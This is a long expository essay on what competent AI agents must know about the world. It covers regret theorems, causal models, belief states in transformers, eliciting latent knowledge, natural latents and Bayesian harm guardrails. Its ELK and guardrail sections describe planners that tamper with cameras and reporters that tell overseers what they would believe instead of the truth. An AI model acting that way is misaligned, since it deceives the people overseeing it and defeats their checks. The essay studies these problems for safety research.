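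Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a second, each with probability 1/2, regardless of earlier flashes. One possible mechanism has a single hidden state and tosses a coin for the colour. Another has two hidden states, one for each colour, and moves to either with probability 1/2. The hidden transition probabilities are 1 in the first mechanism and 1/2 in the second. An agent can know the exact probability of every sequence of flashes without knowing which mechanism produces them, so nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices.

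### Predictive states

We can avoid the problem by describing a situation without hidden states. A test $T$ is a sequence of actions together with a set of observation sequences that count as success. Let $p_T(h)$ be the probability that the test succeeds if the agent carries out those actions after history $h$. The predictive state, which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2001, is the list of these probabilities for all tests. The two lamp mechanisms have the same predictive state because it refers only to what the agent can do and see.

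In the tiger problem, one test is "listen once and hear the tiger on the left". Listening is 85% accurate, so if the agent assigns probability $b$ to the tiger being on the left, the test succeeds with probability $0.15 + 0.7b$, which determines $b$.

| Sounds heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Chance that the next sound comes from the left |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.97 | 0.83 |
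| right, left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| right, right, right, left | 0.03 | 0.17 |

All three histories end with the same sound, so an agent that remembered only its last observation could not tell them apart, even though they require different forecasts.

### What low regret forces an agent to remember

Nayebi turns each test into a two-way bet. The agent reports whether it expects the test to succeed or fail, the environment then runs the prescribed actions, and the agent wins if its report was right. Let $m = |p_T(h) - \tfrac12|$ be the margin, the distance of the test from a coin flip. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent picks the worse bet with probability $w$, it loses $2mw$ compared with the best policy. Dividing by the best success rate gives its normalised regret:

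$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For a test with an 80% chance of success, $m = 0.3$ and the fraction is 0.75. An agent that picks the wrong side 10% of the time wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, a regret of 7.5%. An observer who knows the regret can also use the identity to calculate an upper bound on how often the agent bets wrongly. If the average regret is 2% and half of all bets have a margin of at least 0.3, the agent picks the wrong side in at most 5.3% of those bets.

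Because the argument relies only on an average, it can apply to agents that fail some goals completely, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. Nayebi also proves, under this weaker condition, a version of the recovery theorem for fully observed environments and agents that may randomise.

The result about memory follows from comparing two histories. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after both, but some test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. The agent has to bet in the same way both times, so the probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1. If such cases make up a share $q$ of the evaluation, then

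$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; \frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

A tiger agent that remembers only the last sound has this problem with the first and last rows of the table. If it always bets on "left", it does as well as possible after the first row's history, but after the last row's history it wins 17% of the time instead of 83%. Its average regret over the two histories is about 0.40, and no other way of betting would reduce it. Low regret therefore requires a memory that separates histories with different futures, provided the evaluation gives enough weight to testing that difference.

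The theorem limits what an agent may forget, but not how it stores what it remembers. An agent that stores its complete transcript satisfies the theorem without compressing anything into a belief, because it never merges two histories. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and their memories keep only the distinctions those bets require, then their memories are the same up to a relabelling of the contents.

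Good betting also does not reveal the whole predictive state. In Nayebi's counterexample, an environment will show only 0s from now on with probability $r$, and otherwise only 1s. Whether $r$ is 0.6 or 0.9, the agent should bet on every test that the 0s would pass and against every other test. Its bets are the same in both cases, although its forecasts should differ.

The observer can estimate the size of a probability by offering the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of winning, which serves the same purpose as the urn in the rain-ticket example for Savage's theorem. With $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, the observer's estimate of $p_T(h)$ is the average probability with which the agent chooses the test. If the agent's average regret on these choices is $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries,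 the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.15 if average regret is 1%, and at most 0.05 if there is no regret.

This method recovers forecasts one history and one test at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover a compact rule for updating them, provided that a finite set of core tests linearly determines all the others and the observer can question the agent at several suitable histories. Nayebi considers the second condition realistic for restricted workflows that someone can reset.

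### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes reaches a stronger-sounding conclusion, that a competent agent's choices reveal the true transition probabilities even if the agent cannot see the states. This is consistent with the lamp example because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states. For example, an agent asked to make the hidden transition happen more than 30 times in 100 tries succeeds if the transition happens that often, whether or not the agent can tell.

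The proof relies on the agent having no deadline. An agent that acts at random will eventually reach every state and try every action there, so it needs knowledge only to choose its side of the bet, and can then act at random without doing any worse. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state produces the same observation. In such a world the agent could not learn the probabilities by watching, and would need to get them from its designers or from a trainer who can see the states and reports which goals succeeded. Cifuentes adds that an agent whose goals concern only observations need not know the probabilities, and that penalising delay might make the theorem false. Nayebi classes the result as one about fully observed goals, not as an answer to what an agent must infer from partial observations.

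The same proof covers agents that randomise, but with a larger error bound. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet always achieves at least half the best success rate, so the failure parameter $\delta$ must be below 1/2. For a transition with probability 0.3, 100 tries and $\delta = 0.2$, the error bound is 0.081, compared with 0.051 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes proved that goals with only two sequences are enough to estimate a transition's probability $p$ if the agent is deterministic and the environment is fully observed. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agent bets on either $r$ occurrences of the transition in a row, which have probability $p^r$, or $n$ failures in a row, which have probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 100$, a perfect agent bets on the occurrences up to $r = 29$ and on the failures from $r = 30$, which places $p$ between 0.297 and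 0.302. Each further occurrence multiplies $p^r$ by 0.3, so even an agent with $\delta = 0.4$ switches at most one step late. The error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original theorem.

### What adapting to change requires

The theorems so far concern new goals in an unchanged environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. The paper represents the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities given its direct causes. An intervention sets or alters a variable from outside, without changing how the others respond to their causes.

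Suppose a captain should stay in port if the chance of a storm is above one half. Storms occur on 20% of days. The barometer reads "low" on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones, so a low reading normally means a 69% chance of a storm. The captain then learns that someone has jammed the needle at "low". If storms cause low readings, the chance of a storm is still 20%, and the captain should sail. If low readings caused storms, the chance would be 69%, and the captain should stay. Past records of readings and storms fit both theories equally well, so the captain's choice reveals causal knowledge that is not in the records.

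Varying the probability of an intervention also reveals probabilities. Suppose that, in addition to the jammed needle, some outside intervention brings a storm with probability $\lambda$. A captain who knows that the needle has no effect on the weather should stay in port once the total chance of a storm, $\lambda + 0.2(1-\lambda)$, exceeds 0.5, which happens when $\lambda$ rises above 0.375. An observer who finds this switching point can calculate the original 20% chance of a storm.

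Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. If an agent chooses optimally after every mixture of such changes, its policy determines the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility, including variables it never observes. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned probabilities, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average. An agent with a small regret yields an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, the causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any change and any utility function over the same variables.

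These assumptions are demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable and know which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt also restrict their proof to decisions like the captain's, which does not affect the weather. This excludes most problems where an agent acts on its surroundings over time. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction could be removed, and *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* extends the result in that direction. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites that extension and combines changes with hidden states by having the agent keep a joint belief about the current state and which version of the environment it is in.

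### Causal facts that competence does not reveal

An agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment and still not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, if each state records the barometer reading and the weather at the same moment, the agent can plan using only the transition probabilities, which are consistent with either variable causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

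Knowing the exact effect of every action is not enough to determine counterfactuals. Nayebi proves this with two models equivalent to the following machines. Each has two buttons and a lamp, and whichever button the agent presses, the lamp lights half the time. In the first machine, a hidden coin toss determines whether the lamp lights, regardless of which button is pressed. In the second, the toss determines which of the two buttons will light it. Suppose the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights. If the agent had pressed the right button instead, the lamp would still have lit in the first machine, but not in the second. No sequence of presses can distinguish the machines, because the agent can never press both buttons on the same toss. Whether a drug harmed a particular patient is also a counterfactual question, so a model that predicts the drug's effects perfectly may still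 be unable to answer it.

### Belief states inside transformers

These theorems concern what an agent's behaviour implies, but researchers can also look inside a trained network for something that corresponds to a belief. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained each network only to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each move. They then tested whether the network's internal activity contained the probabilities that a Bayesian observer would assign to the hidden states.

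Their first process has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, whose corners represent certainty about one state. For this process, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the flat projection of these numbers that best matched the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the projection to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not just forced the data into the expected shape.

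A second process shows that the network retains more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but it helps determine the third. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between their representations in the network ($R^2 = 0.95$), while the distances between next-bit forecasts accounted for only 31%. The beliefs were spread over several layers and were not all present in the last one, which only has to produce the forecast.

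These networks take no actions, so Shai and colleagues found a belief about the present without the part of a world-model that predicts what each action would do. Each network was also trained on only one tiny process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether the finding extends to general-purpose models. In its experiments, Qwen3.5-9B, an existing language model, received sequences from hidden Markov models as prompts, with no further training. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the model's activity far better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except the three-state one from 2024, the activity predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did.

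However, a probe fitted to one version of a process worked well only on versions with similar parameters. A supervisor could not use such a probe to read the model's beliefs about something unfamiliar, because fitting it requires knowing the correct beliefs beforehand.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody has a list of its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes searching a model's activity for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, but warns that these shapes can be artifacts. Several features that each cover part of one ordinary variable's range can together span such a shape without representing a mixture of hypotheses. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a network's ability to track beliefs on purely synthetic sequences does not show that it does so in natural language. It proposes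 hiding a variable with known dynamics in text that reads naturally, so that researchers can compare the model's activity with the correct beliefs.

### Accurate predictors without a coherent model

Keyon Vafa and co-authors (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a network can predict accurately and still have an incoherent world-model. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from their activity. Vafa and co-authors then tested coherence by checking whether routes to the same intersection allowed the same continuations, and whether routes to different intersections differed in some continuation. The networks often failed both tests. The street map that best fitted their outputs contained roads that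 could not exist, and unexpected detours caused many routes to fail.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and co-authors trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets, to test whether it would use Newton's law of gravitation. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best fit them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

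These networks were small and predate current models, but newer evidence suggests that the gap between prediction and use persists in systems built for planning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes a platform for testing learned world-models that a planner uses to choose actions. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. Even mild visual changes to the scene sharply reduced planning success for most models.

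### Why the theorems and the failures are compatible

The theorems establish what an agent must know if it does well on a specified range of tasks, but the networks failed outside the range on which they had done well. Proposing legal turns on typical routes does not show that a network can navigate from any intersection after any detour, so no theorem implies that it has an accurate map. Such a network may lose little by having an inaccurate one. Suppose it represents two intersections as one, although they differ after a detour, and this difference matters in one test out of a thousand. By Nayebi's inequality, the error adds only 0.0005 to the average regret, even if the correct bets are certain and opposite.

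In Shai and colleagues' second process, by contrast, every third bit depends on the distinction that the next-bit forecast does not show, so a network that lost that distinction would make errors throughout training. Vafa and co-authors' comparison of training data supports this explanation. Networks trained on random walks through the city, which lead to situations that efficient drivers avoid, did much better on the coherence tests than networks trained on shortest routes.

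A network can predict planetary orbits without representing forces, because a planet's recent path is enough to extrapolate its position. Training it on positions alone doesn't require it to apply one law to every solar system. An agent that had to predict the effect of adding a planet or doubling the sun's mass would face the kind of change that Richens and Everitt's theorem covers.

The probe results are also compatible with an incoherent world-model. A probe that finds the current intersection shows that the network contains this information, but the network may not use it consistently when it chooses a turn. Researchers often test whether a network uses the information by altering the internal representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this test can be circular as proof of a world-model, because an agent that responds correctly to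 every such alteration already satisfies conditions close to those that imply a causal model. The test is still informative about whether a particular network uses what a probe finds, because a network can fail it.

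## Matching the world-model's concepts to human ones

A researcher can fit a probe for a taxi's current intersection because a map lists all the intersections, but there is no such list for many of the things people want an AI system to protect. Suppose a hospital wants a system to keep its patients healthy. Health is not one of the system's inputs, so if the world-model represents it at all, it does so as a latent variable inferred from other things, without a label the hospital would recognise. The model might also merge health with something that usually accompanies it, such as a reassuring chart.

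To give the system a goal stated in terms of health, its designers have to find the quantity in its model that corresponds to health, and find it again whenever the system replaces that model with a better one.

### When a better model replaces the old one

An agent's goal can lose its meaning when the agent changes its ontology. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only a reward signal, which is the same input whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is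 only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate it.

He proposes a method for models with finitely many states. A map $\phi$ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones and requires that each model can simulate the other. If the matrix $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities for action $x$ and $A$ the probabilities of observations, then

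$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi,$$

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The same must hold with the models exchanged. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total relative entropy between the two sides as small as possible.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, with a second goal added for comparison.

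| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected. With the second goal, the middle cell gets about half the utility, as if standing there were a gamble between two old cells. But an agent in the middle cell may know exactly where it is. If the designer wanted the agent one step from the left end, the middle cell should be worth 0. If the designer wanted it anywhere in the middle but nearer the left end than the right, the correct value is less clear and can't be determined from the old model.

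The map also predicts badly there. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, it is certain to reach new cell 4, but translating into the old model, taking the step and translating back gives that cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not tractable for large models. The method is also limited because $\phi$ depends only on the structure of the two models. Suppose the old model has one state for a quiet patient with a normal pulse, and the new model splits it into one state for a recovering patient and another for a heavily sedated patient. Both new states map to the old one and get the same utility, although the hospital would want the system to prefer recovery.

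### Asking the model

Instead of translating a goal, the designers could train the system to answer questions in human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why the answers might be unreliable. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras are unreliable, but the predicted pictures do not show this. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

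Suppose the designers add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions, and train it on questions whose answers people can check. Two kinds of reporter would do well: a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. They answer the question "Is the cargo in the warehouse?" as follows.

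| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo present, camera working | Cargo | Yes | Yes |
| Cargo stolen, camera working | Empty floor | No | No |
| Cargo stolen, photograph of cargo in front of the lens | Cargo | No | Yes |

This is an identifiability problem. A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of data would determine it. Let $r_T(z)$ be the translator's answer when the model's internal state is $z$, and $r_H(x)$ the simulator's answer when people see $x$. If $r_T(z) = r_H(x)$ in every training case, any score that depends only on the answers is the same for both reporters, however many cases there are. The two lamp mechanisms with identical flashes had the same problem, but the difference between them never affected anything the agent could observe, whereas the two reporters can disagree outside training about whether the cargo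 is still in the warehouse.

Adding the third situation to the training data may not help. If the photograph fools the trainers who label the data, they will mark "yes" as correct, and training will favour the simulator. The trainers could stage some thefts themselves and label those correctly. That would rule out a reporter that trusts the camera, but one that predicts what the trainers believe would still answer correctly, because the trainers know about the thefts they staged.

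### Attempts to identify the honest reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The paper defines honesty, and separates what the human can observe from what is latent, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how an agent's decisions and goals depend on other variables.

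The theorem rules out certainty but does not show that honest agents are unlikely. Training usually favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It might favour the direct translator, or it might favour the simulator, especially if the model already predicts people well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* notes that training on flawless answers rewards an AI equally for telling the truth and for saying what the questioner thinks is true.

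The theorem also leaves room for methods that examine the model's internals. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves an identifiability result for language models. It assumes that latent concepts $z_1, \ldots, z_\ell$ generate the text, that the possible next words are varied enough, and that the context $x$ almost determines the concepts. The model's internal representation $f(x)$ is then approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' posterior probabilities:

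$$f(x) \approx \mathbf{A}\begin{pmatrix}\log p(z_1 \mid x)\\ \vdots \\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\end{pmatrix} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Each entry on the right is a list with one number for every value the concept can take. The result gives researchers a reason to use linear methods to look for concepts. But they still have to work out the mixing matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and decide which component corresponds to, say, honesty. The result also does not cover concepts that the context leaves uncertain. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing guarantees of this kind apply only to particular types of model, and propose a common framework for identifying latent structure and extrapolating from it.

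*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how the reporter generalises. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells the model how good the oversight is. In use, the model is told that its evaluator is ideal. The method relies on the model having learned what better evaluators reward and extrapolating from that. But the training data contain only evaluators that exist, so a model that treats "ideal" as "the best evaluator seen so far" fits the data equally well.

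Experiments are more encouraging when researchers already know the answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 language models, which have correct information about politically sensitive topics but are trained to withhold it. The techniques that recovered the most facts were writing the beginning of the model's answer, showing it examples in the prompt, and training it further to be honest. The best techniques also worked on larger open-weight models. For detecting lies, asking a language model to classify the answers came close to the best possible result, and probes of internal activity did about as well with less computation. However, these models state their knowledge in ordinary language and the researchers could check every answer, so the experiments do not test whether the same techniques work for facts that no person can check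 or for concepts that have no human name.

### Natural latents

Asking the model questions assumes that it has a concept close enough to the human one to report on. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee this. In their setup, two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observed parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts for everything that links the two parts, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value.

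Alice's latent is natural if it meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that either part of the world alone is enough to work out its value. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Someone can measure it in any moderately large region, and given the temperature, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately. We can measure the errors in bits:

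$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \varepsilon_{\text{red}} \ \text{ for } j = 1, 2.$$

The first quantity is the information that the two parts still share once $\Lambda$ is known. The second is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one part. If Bob's latent mediates with error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and Alice's is redundant with error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

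$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

With no errors, Bob's latent determines Alice's completely. Both parts of the world contain the value of $\Lambda^A$, and $\Lambda^B$ contains everything the two parts have in common, so it must contain that value too.

Conversely, Alice's latent must be natural if she wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$, and he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also a function of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

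### A coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error terms with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. Unless the bias is close to one half, the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Someone who sees only the second batch is therefore left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

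The majority is not a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches have in common. The exact bias is not one either, because no finite number of flips determines it. A compromise is to round the bias, so that the agent records only which of several equal intervals contains it. The table gives the approximate errors for the rounded bias. The two batches share about 3.9 bits in total.

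| What the latent records | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which half contains the bias | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Which tenth | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Which hundredth | 0.01 | 2.3 |

Coarse intervals are easy to recover from one batch but leave the batches dependent, while fine intervals leave less dependence but are harder to recover. If Alice's latent is the tenths and Bob's latent fully explains the link between the batches, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.62 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of the 3.3 bits needed to specify a tenth.

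More data allows a finer resolution. With 100 times as many flips, intervals of one hundredth give nearly the same errors as intervals of one tenth do here, although the batches then share about 7.2 bits. So the bias is only approximately a natural latent, and only at a resolution that suits the amount of data.

### Where the conditions fail

Many pairs of variables have no good natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either variable and the two variables are independent given that quantity. The surface and core temperatures of the stone in the field, which match 90% of the time, don't meet this condition. If the latent is the surface temperature, knowing the core temperature still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If the latent is a constant, it is perfectly redundant but explains none of the 0.53 bits of information the two temperatures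 share.

The theorem also requires the agents to divide the observations in the same way and make the same predictions about them. A capable AI system will predict many things better than its supervisors. The theorem can still apply to observations that both predict the same way, but that excludes the cases where the system's extra knowledge would be most useful.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is a complete recording of $X_1$, it determines Alice's concept, but extracting the concept may take as much work as inferring it from the raw data. The theorem puts no limit on that work. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

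### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a world-model has many concepts that apply to different parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers whole systems of latent variables. Each latent has a scope, the set of observed variables it helps to reconstruct. Answering a question about some of the observed variables requires reading every latent whose scope includes any of them. In a good system, those latents never contain much more information than the answer does.

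*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen from two in that topic. Any two words together contain three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice within it. If we store each word separately, we have to read four bits to get two words, because both include the topic. Storing the topic once, with all three words as its scope, reduces this to three. If we give the topic the wrong scope, words 2 and 3 only, a question about words 1 and 2 again requires reading four bits.

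A condensation is perfect if answering each question takes the minimum amount of information. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree in the sense that, for any scope, the latent in one is a function of the other's latents with that scope or a wider one. They show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case. However, a condensation generally yields only a weaker kind of natural latent, which is recoverable when any one observed variable is left out but not necessarily from each variable alone.

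The theory has similar gaps. In *Condensation*, a 2025 review, Abram Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation, or even an approximately perfect one, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) proposes finding examples less artificial than the dice it uses. It also describes random walks that have two reasonable systems in which each variable in one corresponds to a small group of variables in the other, rather than to a single one.

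Kirchner used the reading cost to compare ways of splitting a network's activity into features. On data with known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which represents each input with a few active features out of many, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On a task where GPT-2 had to recognise a repeated word, a simpler statistical method did better. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim, that two systems with good scores find the same concepts.

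### Whether people value natural concepts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that separate minds already converge on many concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the candidate meanings beforehand. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and researchers can sometimes merge parts of different networks. The theory suggests that this convergence happens because a natural latent contains the least information needed to fully explain how the observed parts are related, which gives a system with limited capacity an incentive to represent it.

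The evidence is stronger for concepts like "dog" than for "honest" or "fair", about which people disagree even after many examples. Health may be an intermediate case, since a patient's pulse, blood tests and speech all carry information about it. But if a patient tells one nurse that she wants to die at home, and no other observation reflects her wish, then the wish isn't a natural latent, even though it may matter a great deal. The converse half of the theorem then implies that another agent could predict all the same observations with latents that do not determine her wish. One commenter on *Condensation* doubts that methods from physics and information theory have any obvious relevance to values.

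Even a concept that is very nearly natural may not be safe to optimise. The theorem's errors are averages, so they give little weight to rare cases. Suppose "the cargo is in the warehouse" and "the camera shows cargo" differ in one case out of a thousand. Knowing whether one is true then leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. A translation with an error that small could still substitute the camera's picture for the cargo. In ordinary use the mistake would seldom matter, but a planner that searches for actions with good predicted results could choose exactly the actions that make the two differ.

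## Safety guarantees that rest on a world-model

If a planner might fool the camera instead of protecting the cargo, its designers can add a guardrail. This is a separate program that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate comes from the guardrail's own world-model, which may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way for a guardrail to calculate an upper limit on the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true.

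### The most pessimistic plausible theory

A guardrail must estimate the harm an action could cause without knowing which theory of the world is correct. This is like relying on a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote is unsafe because that member may be in the minority. Acting on the highest estimate of harm from any member is safe but very cautious, so the guardrail first removes the members whose theories the evidence has made implausible.

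To do this, it ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and adds up their posterior weights in that order. A hypothesis $\nu$ stays in the plausible set $\mathcal{M}^{\alpha}_{h}$ if its own weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total that includes it. Let $H$ be the event that harm occurs, $\mu$ the true theory and $w(\mu)$ its prior weight. If $\alpha < \delta\, w(\mu)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action $a$,

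$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mu}(H \mid h, a) \;\le\; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\alpha}_{h}} \Pr\nolimits_{\nu}(H \mid h, a).$$

The proof uses the quantity $1/w(\mu \mid h)$, which never rises on average when $\mu$ generates the observations. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality implies that such a quantity has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta\,w(\mu)$, which is more than $\alpha$. Since the running total is at most 1, the true theory then always stays in the set, and the maximum is at least as high as the true theory's estimate. The observations need not be independent.

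Suppose a guardrail began with four equally weighted hypotheses about a chemical plant, and the controller now proposes to open a valve.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 30% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the plausible set is A, B and C, and the bound is 30%. The average over the posterior is 2.4%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the bound. The true theory had a prior weight of 1/4, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 0.02/0.25 = 92%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.005 raises this probability to 98%, but D then joins the set and the bound becomes 90%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 leaves only A and B in the set, which lowers the bound to 1%, below the average, and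 the guarantee's minimum probability to 60%.

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can eventually rely on the single hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, which here is C. However, the theorem does not establish how many observations are needed before this is safe.

### What the bound needs

The true theory must be in the hypothesis class. In the earlier example of a machine that displays coin flips and sometimes jams, one hypothesis was right about the coin but made jams far too rare, and the other was right about the jams but wrong about the coin. The first predicted the observations better overall, so a guardrail with only these two hypotheses would soon drop the second and then badly underestimate the danger of every job.

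Including more hypotheses makes it more likely that one is true, but it also lowers the prior weight of each. Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, where a 90% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.0001. An agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. When $\alpha$ was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, so the experiment does not show a clear benefit from pessimism.

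The limit applies to each action separately. If every action carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 93%.

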